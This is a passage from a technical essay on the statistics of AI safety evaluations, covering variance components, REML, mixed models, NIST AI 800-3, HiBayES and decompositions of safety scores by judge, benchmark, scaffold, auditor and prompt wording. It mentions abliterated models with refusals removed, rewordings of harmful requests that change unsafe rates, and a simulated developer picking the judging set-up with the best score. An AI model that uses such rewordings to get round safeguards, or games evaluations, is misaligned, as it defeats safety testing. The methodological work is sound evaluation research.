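The equations above assume the same number of responses in every cell. Real tests lose some responses, for example when a service fails or a judge returns no label. Researchers then usually use *restricted maximum likelihood*, or REML. Maximum likelihood finds the component values that make the observed data most probable, and it can use whatever cells exist. Plain maximum likelihood underestimates the variance between groups because it treats estimated averages as if they were known. For the three averages 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, this amounts to dividing the sum of the squared deviations by 3 instead of 2. REML accounts for having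 estimated the averages. With complete, balanced data and no negative estimates, it gives the same answers as the mean squares.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used both methods on a safety study that crossed six models with four benchmarks and four scaffolds, the software wrapped around a model. Gemini 3 Pro had no valid results on the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The mean-square analysis therefore had to drop that model, whereas REML kept all six by using the 92 of 96 cells that had valid results. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25 with mean squares and 0.37 with REML.

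REML cannot make up for terms missing from the statistical model. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) repeated questions about brands to several language models and fitted the combination of model and prompt as its only random effect. The resulting variance components can show how much responses vary within a combination, but they cannot separate differences between models from differences between prompts.

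A variance estimated by subtracting mean squares can come out negative. If the unsafe rates in the example had come from 10 responses per cell instead of 20, the noise in each cell's rate would be about 0.0157. That exceeds the remainder mean square of 0.0133, so the estimated interaction variance would be −0.0024. A true variance can't be negative, so the sensible reading is that the interaction is too small for this study to detect. Most researchers replace such values with zero, as the essay-marking study did. This slightly inflates estimates on average, because it removes errors in one direction but not the other. Many zeros in a published decomposition are a sign that the study was too small for the number of terms.

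### Log-odds and probabilities

Analysis of variance adds effects on the probability scale, so it can predict rates below 0 or above 1. It also uses one noise variance for all cells. In the example, that variance is 0.149, but the estimates for individual cells include 0 for the two where A never responded unsafely and 0.25 for C on prompt 2.

A *logistic mixed model* avoids both problems. It adds the effects on the log-odds scale, converts the sum to a probability, and treats each response as a coin toss weighted by that probability. "Mixed" means that some effects are fixed and others random. The model belongs to a wider family called generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs).

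*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fitted such models to results from two benchmarks, the bias test BBQ and SafetyBench, to measure the effect of conditions such as web search. Each prompt had its own random intercept, a term that makes it easier or harder by the same amount under every condition. This accounts for repeated use of the same prompts, but it assumes that search changes the log-odds equally for every prompt. If search helps on some prompts and hurts on others, the reported intervals may be too narrow.

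The choice of scale affects the variance components, including whether there is an interaction. Suppose two models have log-odds of −4 and −2 for an unsafe response to a blunt request, and a cover story adds 2 to both. On the log-odds scale, the story affects both models equally, so there is no interaction. In probabilities, it raises the first model's unsafe rate from 2% to 12% and the second's from 12% to 50%, so an analyst would find the second model especially vulnerable to the story. Both analyses are correct on their own scale, but a buyer who cares how many unsafe responses users will receive needs the probabilities.

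Percentages of variance are harder to calculate on the log-odds scale, because the random effects are in log-odds while the chance variation in each binary outcome is on the probability scale. *Using multi-level regression to determine associations and estimate causes and effects*, a guide for anaesthetists comparing hospitals, explains that the two variances can't be compared directly and describes two ways around this.

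One is to imagine a hidden tendency behind each response. The response is unsafe if the tendency plus a random disturbance passes a threshold. In the logistic model, the disturbance has variance π²/3, or about 3.29. If a random effect has variance s on the log-odds scale, its share of the hidden variance is s/(s + 3.29). *Multilevel proportional odds modeling of anaemia prevalence* uses this formula to find how much of the variation in childhood anaemia in Ethiopia lies between local districts. With several random effects, the denominator is the sum of all their variances plus 3.29.

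*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) gives typical figures for AI tests. In its multiple-choice questions on subjects such as teaching and diet, the groups of questions had standard deviations of 0.78 to 1.58 in log-odds. Squaring these gives variances of 0.61 to 2.5, which the formula converts to shares of 16% to 43%.

The other way is to simulate many random effects, convert each to a probability, and see how much the probabilities vary. For a variance of 2.5, this gives a share of about 31% if the average rate is 50%, and about 9% if the average rate is 2%. The latent formula gives 43% in both cases because it doesn't include the average rate. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017) make the same criticism in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, arguing that the constant 3.29 implies that every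 data set has equally noisy observations. In their simulated data on beetles, where two colours were about equally common, the beetles' home population accounted for 22.6% of the variation by the latent formula and 19.5% by a formula that approximates the observed scale.

The gap is much wider for safety tests, since good models seldom respond unsafely. A latent share of 43% for prompts doesn't mean that prompts account for 43% of the variance in the labels, and it can't be compared with a share from an analysis of variance, even one of the same responses.

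### NIST AI 800-3

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the case for these statistical models in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard mostly reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite knowledge questions in many languages. All three test capability, but the statistics apply equally to unsafe rates.

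The report distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all questions of a similar kind. In the terms of generalizability theory, questions are fixed for benchmark accuracy and random for generalized accuracy.

This distinction greatly changes the standard error. In the worked example, C's unsafe rate is 0.5. If only these four prompts matter, sampling noise is the sole source of error, and the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If the prompts represent a larger set, the choice of prompts also adds error. C's rates on the four prompts vary widely (0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9), so the standard error rises to about 16 points.

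Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences between questions as error. Some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that its model beat a rival on the benchmark without having shown that it would win on other similar questions.

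Keller and colleagues compared three methods of estimating generalized accuracy, which gave similar estimates. The simple average had the widest intervals, an average that used several attempts per question had narrower ones, and the GLMM had the narrowest. The GLMM is more precise because it relies on extra assumptions, and they claim this advantage only when the GLMM fits the data well.

The GLMM also divides the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On the argument task, questions differed less, and the models answered each one less consistently. The same information would be useful in safety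 testing, since an unsafe rate of 17% could come from a few requests that always get an unsafe response or from many that occasionally do.

Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond had higher estimated difficulties than physics or biology questions, but the question writers' own difficulty ratings hardly predicted which questions were hard for the models. If the same is true of safety prompts, a prompt writer's sense of which requests are "borderline" may be a poor guide to which ones models handle badly.

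### Few models, wide intervals

A G study can have thousands of responses and still estimate the variance between models imprecisely, because precision is limited by the number of models. The worked example has two degrees of freedom for models. Assuming normally distributed effects, a rough 95% interval for the model component of 0.0367 runs from 0.008 to 1.6. The upper end is impossible, since the variance of a rate between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. Collecting 20,000 responses per cell would hardly narrow this interval.

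With 22 models, as in the NIST study, the interval for the mean square would run from about 0.6 to 2 times the estimate. With two models, it would run from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate. aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, the guide to an R package for such studies, uses two models in its simulated example, which is enough to show how the commands work but too few for a precise estimate. The package also treats the test case as the object of measurement and models as a source of error, so its coefficients measure how well a test separates easy cases from hard ones. A tester who wants to separate models has to swap the roles.

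*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows the problem in a real safety study. Its coefficient, estimated from five models, was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. REML gave 0.37, with an interval from 0 to 0.89. The estimate rose to 0.58 when the sycophancy benchmark was left out and fell to 0 when data that the study had excluded were included. The data are compatible both with a test that doesn't distinguish between models and with one that separates them well.

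Anand's solution is to emphasise the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest gap between two models that the test can reliably distinguish from error. It is 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance), which doesn't involve the variance between models. Even with 42 systems, Anand's interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself, while the minimum detectable difference was accurate to about 7%. In the worked example, the minimum detectable difference is 16 percentage points. The relative error there has only six degrees of freedom, and allowing for that raises the minimum to 20 points, the same as the gap between A and B.

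### Bayesian multilevel models and HiBayES

Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each component before the test, and combine it with the data to get a *posterior* distribution. Software usually draws thousands of plausible sets of components from the posterior. Hardy and Kim calculated their generalizability coefficient for each draw, so the spread of the results gave an interval directly. A suitable prior rules out negative estimates, but the posterior average is then always above zero, even for a facet that has no effect.

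The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a free package, HiBayES, for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to analyse tests whose results come in layers, such as repeated attempts within questions, questions within subjects and subjects within a benchmark. AISI's *HiBayES* page gives cost as one motive, because a single task for an AI agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation and leave the tester with little data. According to the *Getting Started* guide, the package reads logs from Inspect, AISI's testing software, fits the chosen models, checks that the fitting has settled on stable values, and produces tables and plots. The guide warns that the package is still in development and that its functions will change.

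HiBayES relies on *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and moves it further when the group has little data. In one demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all responses is about 78% because most of the questions were reasoning questions, while the HiBayES estimate of overall performance is midway between the coding and reasoning scores.

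Pooling reduces error on average, but in safety testing it can understate the result the tester most needs to see. If a model is safe in eleven categories and dangerous in the twelfth, and the twelfth has few prompts, pooling pulls the estimated rate of unsafe responses in that category towards the lower rates in the others.

Priors can strongly affect estimates of variance components, even when they have little effect on averages over thousands of responses. In the Claude demonstration, the prior for the standard deviation between subjects was a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1, which puts 95% of its weight below 0.2. Coding and reasoning each lie about 0.9 from their midpoint in log-odds, but a rough calculation with that prior puts the most probable standard deviation at about 0.35. The two subject scores are estimated from plenty of data, so the prior has little influence on them,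 but it would badly distort a D study that used the component. HiBayES's *Statistical Models* page lists a variant with exponential priors for cases where the half-normal ones are too restrictive. A careful analyst would fit both and report how much the components change.

The ready-made statistical models on that page are either nested hierarchies or regressions with fixed effects. A G study that crosses AI models with prompts and treats both as random therefore needs a custom statistical model, which the package allows.

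Most of these methods assume that effects follow a bell curve. Luettgau and colleagues ran o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary logistic model fitted this pattern less well than a *beta-binomial* one, which lets the success rate for each combination of model and task vary around its predicted value. That extra variation is close to interaction in a G study. Safety data may well have the same all-or-nothing shape if a model reliably refuses most prompts and reliably answers a few. A tester with more than one response per cell can check by plotting the unsafe rate in each cell before choosing a statistical model.

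## What have full decompositions of safety scores found?

Three studies that split the variance in safety scores by source each found a different largest source. Messing found that the judges contributed most, *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the choice of benchmark did, and Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, found that the model under test did. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies varied different things and calculated percentages of different totals.

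### Three judges and 141 responses

Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate's public demonstration set, three per hazard category, and sent them to four models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 responses. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) judged every response as safe or unsafe. Each judge rated each response eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

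The "prompt" wording effect that Messing reports is the effect of changing the instructions given to the judge. Messing did not vary the wording of the user's request, so the results don't show whether a model becomes less safe when a user rephrases a request.

Messing analyses the average verdict over all 141 responses. The analysis does not compare the four tested models, and it counts differences between models, hazards and requests as differences between responses.

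In the current revision of the study, four sources account for nearly all the variance of that average:

| Source | Share | Do more responses reduce it? | Do more judges reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges: some flag more responses than others | 43.8% | No | Yes |
| Responses: some are worse than others | 20.8% | Yes | No |
| Response-by-judge interaction: judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% | Yes | Yes |
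| Instruction-by-judge interaction: a wording makes one judge stricter but not another | 12.4% | No | Yes |

An April 2026 version of the study used the same design but found a different largest source of variance, the response-by-judge interaction, at 43.9%. This is close to the later version's 43.8% only by coincidence, since the April figure is a share of the variance of a single verdict and the later one is a share of the variance of the average.

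Both can be true because the judges were unanimous on most responses, which were plainly safe, and disagreed on the borderline ones, about 6% of the total. A single verdict therefore depends mostly on the response and on how that judge reads it, and hardly at all on how strict the judge is in general. By a calculation from the two sets of figures, general strictness explains less than 1% of the variance of a single verdict. But averaging over 141 responses and three judges divides the response-by-judge component by 423 and the strictness component only by three, so the variance that remains in the average comes mostly from strictness.

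### Why more prompts do not reduce judge variance

Let r stand for responses, j for judges, w for the wordings of the judge's instruction and e for noise. With R responses, J judges, W wordings and K repeats, and leaving temperature aside, the variance of the average verdict is

σ²(r)/R + σ²(j)/J + σ²(w)/W + σ²(rj)/RJ + σ²(rw)/RW + σ²(wj)/WJ + σ²(e)/RWJK

Three of the seven terms do not contain R, so collecting more responses does not shrink them. They are the judges' general strictness, the general effect of the instruction, and the interaction between the two.

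Suppose three judges flag 4%, 6% and 8% of a model's responses. Collecting another 10,000 responses would measure those rates more precisely, but the rates would stay about the same, and three other judges might have averaged 5% or 7%. The judges' rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, so the choice of judges gives the average a standard error of about 1.2 points. With 141 responses, the choice of prompts gives a 6% rate a larger standard error, 2 points. With 12,000 responses, the size of AILuminate, that falls to 0.2 points, much less than the error from the choice of judges.

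Messing's variance shares show the same thing. Strictness and the instruction-by-judge interaction make up 56% of the variance. At least that share would remain even with unlimited responses, so adding responses could reduce the standard error by a quarter at most. With 1,000 responses, as in one AILuminate category, strictness alone would account for about two thirds of the remaining variance.

Doubling the judges from three to six would remove about 36% of the variance, while doubling the responses would remove about a fifth. Using one judge instead of three would multiply the variance by about two and a half. These projections assume that any new judges would differ from each other about as much as the first three did.

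Messing's April version recommended the opposite, adding responses before judges, because doubling the responses would cut the variance by 38.7%. Its formula had no term for judge strictness because Messing treated the choice of judge as fixed. Removing strictness from the revised shares gives projections that nearly match April's, so the reversal comes from counting strictness, not from new data. The April advice works for a tester who will always use the same three judges, but the later figures are more suitable for a score meant to generalize to other judges.

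Even without the strictness term, the April projections favoured extra judges over repeated verdicts. Compared with one judge using one instruction, three judges using three instructions each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full experiment cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 3%. At the prices Messing paid, nine verdicts per response would cost only about $25 for a 12,000-prompt test.

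Conventional practice leaves out these sources of variance. In the April version, a 95% interval calculated from a single judge and instruction contained the true value only 80% of the time in the safety test. Messing also simulated a developer who tries several judging set-ups and reports the one with the best score. On the safety data, this improved the score by about 6 percentage points, which is as large as the unsafe rate.

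### How much the judge's instructions matter

In Messing's results, rewording the judge's instructions accounted on its own for under 5% of the variance of a single verdict. Messing calls this a lower bound because a language model wrote the rewordings, and they may be more alike than rewordings by different researchers would be.

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) found a much larger effect in a different kind of judge. They used seven open models that read images and text, including versions of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. Each model had to label an input safe or unsafe, and the score was the probability it gave to "unsafe" as its first word. They wrote 15 versions of the instruction with the same task and labels and ran them on two benchmarks, UnsafeBench and HoliSafe-Bench.

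The probability for the same input varied across the 15 versions of the instruction, with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 depending on the model and benchmark. The maximum possible for a quantity between 0 and 1 is about 0.5. A filter that blocks everything above a set probability could therefore block or pass the same image depending on the wording of the instruction. Some versions also allowed an explanation or extra formatting after the label, but 87% of the variation came from rewordings within the same format.

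The two findings are compatible. Messing analysed final verdicts, and a probability can move from 0.70 to 0.95 without changing the verdict. Most of Messing's responses were also easy cases. Weng and colleagues measured something broader, because their standard deviation combines a wording's general effect with its effect on the particular input. Averaging over thousands of inputs leaves only the general effect. They do not report that effect separately, so we can't tell from their figures how much a change in wording would shift an average unsafe rate.

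Averaging the scores from all 15 wordings gave a better probability than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, even when the researchers used the correct answers to pick that wording. A better probability here is one with a lower log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Averaging three wordings gave 60% of the improvement that averaging all 15 gave over a typical single wording.

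### Would better judges agree?

A critic could say Messing's result shows only that three untrained judges disagreed, and that a tester could fix this by calibrating them. Calibrating a judge means adjusting its scores or threshold until it flags as many responses as human raters do. If every judge had the same average strictness, the 43.8% would disappear.

Even with more prompts, the two interactions involving judges would make up 52% of the remaining variance, and differences between responses would make up 37%. Calibrating each judge well, separately for each instruction, would also remove the instruction-by-judge interaction. Collecting more responses would then shrink nearly all the variance that was left.

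Good calibration takes a lot of human labelling, though, so the effort saved on prompts goes into that instead. If a judge and the human raters disagree on 6% of responses, some in each direction, estimating the judge's net bias with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 2,400 human-labelled responses.

Calibration done on one benchmark can also fail on another. Weng and colleagues used labelled examples from UnsafeBench to choose the best wording for each model and to correct its probabilities. The corrected probabilities were off by an average of 4.2 percentage points on new UnsafeBench examples and, without any further fitting, by 13.3 points on HoliSafe-Bench. Correcting the average of all 15 wordings worked slightly less well on UnsafeBench (4.9 points) but better on HoliSafe-Bench (9.7 points). When they set thresholds to flag at most 5% of safe inputs on UnsafeBench,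 the average false-alarm rate on HoliSafe-Bench was above 5%. A safety benchmark whose prompts or tested models change every year would probably need its judges recalibrated each time.

More capable judges may not agree more. In one of Messing's checks, the response-by-judge interaction made up 60.6% of the variance with three leading closed models as judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 28.3% with three open models and 23.8% with the original mixture. These are shares of the total, so the first may be high partly because strong judges are less noisy, which raises the share of every other component. Still, the result suggests that strong models judge borderline cases consistently but differently from one another.

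Very weak judges also underrate severe responses more often. Gautam and colleagues measured how often judges of several sizes rated a response as minor or harmless when GPT-5 had rated it severe. A Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters did so 44% of the time, while versions with 35 and 122 billion both did so about 10% of the time. GPT-5 disagreed with itself in this way 4% of the time.

The 43.8% is imprecise because it comes from three judges, which leaves two degrees of freedom. By the rough method used earlier for three models, its interval would run from about zero to many times the estimate. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the response-by-judge interaction in the April version was always one of the two largest components, at 33% to 45% of the variance of a single verdict. That is reassuring about the interaction, but leaving out one of three judges can't show how a fourth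 would affect the results.

The size of the components also depends on how many responses are borderline. With 94% of the responses safe, the response-by-judge share rose from 43.8% to 87% under a logistic model, and Messing warns against applying such shares to tests with other unsafe rates. The 43.8% is probably too high for AILuminate's ensemble, because MLCommons trained the ensemble's models on human labels and Messing's judges had no such training. Nobody outside MLCommons can check this while the ensemble is secret.

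### When the benchmark is the largest source

*Safety Under Scaffolding* tested whether the software around a model changes its safety. It used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered in four ways: directly, in a loop with simple tools (ReAct), with a second copy of itself as critic (multi-agent), and by splitting the question among several workers and combining their answers (map-reduce).

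The four benchmarks had 2,617 questions covering social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). One response per combination gave 62,808 records, and the October 2026 revision analyses 60,112 of them.

The results have changed since the project's first release. The figures below are eta-squared, the share of the variation among individual responses:

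| Source | February 2026 dashboard | March 2026 preprint | October 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 19.3% | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Model | 8.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Model by benchmark | – | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Scaffold by benchmark | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Model by scaffold | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Residual | – | 74.7% | 77.6% |

Between March and October, the study excluded 2,696 records. In 2,000 of them, the service had used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro to answer the sycophancy questions. The rest were mostly empty responses. Those 2,000 records were only 3% of the data, but they were all the study had for Gemini on the sycophancy benchmark, where it had ranked last. Without them, the interaction between model and benchmark fell by a third, and Gemini's overall safe rate rose from 69.4% to 89.2%. The rate rose because Gemini's average no longer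 included sycophancy, on which every model does badly.

The exclusions can't explain why the model's share fell from 8.1% to 1.0%, because the March preprint used the same 62,808 records as the *Safety Under Scaffolding* dashboard and reported the same 19.3% for benchmarks. The 8.1% must come from a different calculation or a mistake, so the October figures are the better ones to quote.

The large share of variance due to benchmarks doesn't mean that benchmarks are unreliable. TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark test different behaviours and define "safe" differently. Under direct prompting, models gave truthful answers to 83.5% of the TruthfulQA questions but resisted sycophancy on only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. A buyer comparing models on the same four benchmarks can ignore this difference because it affects every model.

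The interaction between model and benchmark does matter to the buyer, even though it accounts for only 1.9% of the variance. As in the worked example above, the share depends on the total, and 77.6% of the total here is residual. The residual combines differences between questions within a benchmark with the models' sampling noise, which the study can't separate because it has one response per combination. Averaged over the roughly 10,000 responses per model, the residual adds only about 0.4 percentage points of error to a model's overall score. The interaction is averaged over only four benchmarks. The study's generalizability analysis implies a model-by-benchmark variance of about 0.007, which still adds about 4 points of error after averaging. Stable differences between the models have a variance of about 0.0007, or a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The choice of benchmarks therefore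 affects a model's average more than the model's general level of safety does.

This is why the study's generalizability coefficient is only about 0.25. Adding benchmarks would raise it slowly, and the study projects 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. Both figures treat benchmarks as a random facet. If a buyer cares about exactly these four properties, benchmarks are fixed, and the same variance components give a coefficient of nearly 0.9. All of these figures are imprecise because they are based on only five models. The study concludes that its data do not justify using a single composite score to decide whether to release a model. That holds for a score meant to represent safety in general, but the evidence against a score limited to the four named properties is much weaker.

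The scaffold's 0.5% share is similarly misleading. Map-reduce cut the safe rate on TruthfulQA by 19 points and raised it by about 7 on both XSTest and OR-Bench, so most of its effect cancels out in the average. On sycophancy, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8.

### When an automated auditor asks the questions

Gautam and colleagues built SimpleAudit for organisations that have no labelled safety benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to advise citizens. An *auditor* model plays the user in a multi-turn conversation that starts from a written scenario. The tested model, or *target*, responds, and a judge grades the whole conversation on a five-step severity scale. SimpleAudit averages the grades into a score from 0 to 100.

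The main experiment used eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law. The targets were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in its normal form and in an *abliterated* form, with its tendency to refuse removed. Four sizes of Qwen3.5 served as auditors and judges, always at least as large as the target, and every combination ran ten times.

The target had a partial eta-squared of 0.52, the auditor 0.28 and the judge 0.25. Partial eta-squared divides a factor's variation by the sum of that variation and the residual, so the figures can add up to more than 1. The shares of total variation are roughly 39% for the target, 14% for the auditor, 12% for the judge and 36% for the residual. These shares are approximate because the design is not balanced.

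Targets unsurprisingly differ when half of them have had their safeguards removed. Gautam and colleagues report similar results when they analysed the normal and abliterated models separately, which makes the result more convincing. But the experiment was meant to show that the tool can detect a large, known difference. It doesn't show that the target would be the main source of variance if a buyer compared two well-trained models of similar safety.

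The auditor is a source of variance that AILuminate lacks because its prompts are fixed. When the researchers added GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, the auditor's partial eta-squared rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18. GPT-5 was such a strong auditor that even the normal models scored badly, and the differences between them shrank sharply. A strong auditor can therefore make models harder to rank, even though it is good at finding failures.

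Gautam and colleagues argue that the judge matters less than 0.25 suggests, because a judge that is 10 points harsher on every model does not change the difference between two models. As evidence, they show that the reliable judges seldom differed by more than one step of severity, but they did not measure how much of the judge's effect is the same for every model. An auditor's effect does not cancel this way, because different auditors expose different weaknesses.

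### Why the largest source differs

| Study | Score analysed | What varied | What stayed the same | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | Average verdict on 141 responses | Responses, judges, judges' instructions, temperature | User's phrasing | Judges, 43.8% of the variance of the average |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | One response, safe or unsafe | Benchmark, model, scaffold | Scoring method within each benchmark | Benchmark, 15.1% of the variation among responses |
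| Gautam and colleagues | Score of one run, 0 to 100 | Target, auditor, judge | The eight scenarios | Target, partial eta-squared 0.52 |
| Weng and colleagues | Probability of "unsafe" for one input | Judge's instruction | Input, task and labels | Instruction, the only source compared |

A study can only detect variance from the factors it varies. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, judges could not have been the largest source of variance, because a program scored about four fifths of the responses by comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key. Only the refusal benchmark needed a language model as judge. When GPT-5.2 rescored a sample, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was at least 0.93 on BBQ and TruthfulQA but only 0.49 on the refusal benchmark. This fits Messing's result, since the judge mattered most where scoring required judgment. Similarly, Gautam and colleagues could not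 have found a large effect of scenarios, because they used the same eight throughout.

The reported shares are also of different totals. If Messing had reported shares of the variance in a single verdict, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* did for a single response, the judges' general strictness would have accounted for less than 1%. If *Safety Under Scaffolding* had reported shares of the error in a model's overall average, the model-by-benchmark interaction would have dominated and the residual would have been close to zero.

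The last difference is the object of measurement. Messing wants an accurate unsafe rate, so absolute error matters and a strict judge is a problem. Gautam and colleagues want to rank the models correctly, so only relative error matters and a judge that is equally strict with every model is harmless. Messing's view fits AILuminate's Excellent grade, while Gautam and colleagues' view partly fits the other four.

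For ranking models, the most important component is the interaction between model and judge, which measures how much judges differ in the models they favour. None of the four studies estimated it. In Messing's design, it is mixed into the response-by-judge interaction. Gautam and colleagues fitted only the separate effects of target, auditor and judge, so the interaction is part of their residual. They also cite a fifth decomposition, by Zhu and colleagues (2026), which splits benchmark scores into scenario, generation, judge and residual components.

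The closest evidence comes from a side experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Five models answered the same 220 questions in multiple-choice form and in their own words. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, and a language model scored the others. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 avoided sycophancy 57.1% of the time in multiple-choice form and 60.0% in its own words. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 42.1% to 75.0%, which reversed the two models' ranking. Because the answer format and the scoring method changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from using a language model as the judge.

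## How much do wording and persona change the score?

Neither Messing nor Gautam and colleagues deliberately varied the wording of a request, so their results don't show how much an unsafe rate depends on the prompt writers' choice of wording.

Rewording can affect results in three ways. A kind of wording, such as slang, may shift the unsafe rate up or down on average across requests and models. Different wordings of one request may also get different results, even if no kind of wording is more dangerous overall, but this variation mostly cancels out in a score averaged over hundreds of requests. Finally, a wording may make one model more likely to respond unsafely and another less likely, which is an interaction between model and wording.

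The average effect of wording can be small even when the interaction between wording and model is large. Suppose model A responds unsafely to 4% of blunt requests and to 10% of the same requests told as stories, while model B does the reverse. Averaged over the two models, the rate is 7% for both wordings, so the average shift is zero. Yet a tester who uses only blunt requests will find A much safer, and one who uses only stories will find B much safer. Adding more requests in the same wording would make each tester more confident in their ranking without resolving the disagreement.

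### The same requests in five forms

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, crossed wording with models directly. They took 370 harmful requests from two older benchmarks and sent each to five models in five forms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses, and its agreement with a human rater beyond chance was 0.86. These are the unsafe rates in percent:

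| Form | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 5.4 | 7.6 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 12.4 |
| English paraphrase | 7.0 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| Chinese translation | 6.2 | 13.5 | 7.8 | 15.1 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| English and Chinese mixed | 4.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.2 | 10.5 |
| Indirect or hypothetical question | 6.2 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

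The averages in the last column differ little, but the models' ranking changes from column to column. DeepSeek-V3 is the least safe model on the original wording and the second safest on indirect questions.

Expected mean squares for these 25 rates give standard deviations of 3.7 percentage points for differences between models, 1.2 for a form's average shift across models, and 3.2 for the interaction between model and form. Chance in the choice of requests can explain at most a quarter of the interaction variance. If the forms are treated as a sample of many possible wordings, a ranking based on one form has a generalizability coefficient of about 0.57, and a ranking based on all five has about 0.87. Five models are too few for precise figures, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their forms are not a sample from any defined population. Two of the forms also change the language. Without them,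 the interaction (2.9 points) is still larger than the average shift (1.9 points) and about as large as the differences between models.

The indirect questions may not be true rewordings. Four of the five models refused them less often than the originals, yet both Gemini models also gave fewer unsafe responses. They seem to have answered the hypothetical questions in general terms without giving harmful help. Claude rated most of the rewordings as keeping the original intent, but a question that invites a general answer is an easier test. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the indirect versions, and the experiment can't show whether that helped it recognise them.

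### How much one request varies

In the same data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate averaged 10.2% over the five forms, but 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe response in at least one form. On average, those requests got an unsafe response in fewer than two of the five forms. These figures imply that between 48% and 86% of the variance in this model's safe-or-unsafe labels lies between wordings of the same request, and the rest lies between requests. For GPT-4o-mini, the share between wordings is 25% to 63%.

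Random variation between attempts explains little of this, at least for the two models that Zhou and colleagues tested for it. They sent the original wording to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times at temperature 0. The text of the responses often changed, but the safety label never did.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing only the original wording underestimates unsafe behaviour. Whether it does depends on how the universe score is defined. The original wording misses many requests that fail in some other form, so it underestimates what a persistent user could get. It does not underestimate the average, since its failure rate of 12.4% is higher than the 10.9% average over all five forms. The share of requests that fail in at least one form also grows as testers add forms, so this share is comparable between benchmarks only if they use the same number and kind of forms.

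Wording also affects whether models answer harmless requests. Depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of the safe prompts in XSTest got an answer in the original wording and a refusal in another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tested 2,000 harmless requests in five paraphrases each on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT models. Some models with similar false refusal rates differed greatly in how consistently they treated paraphrases of the same request.

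### Twenty rewordings in SORRY-Bench

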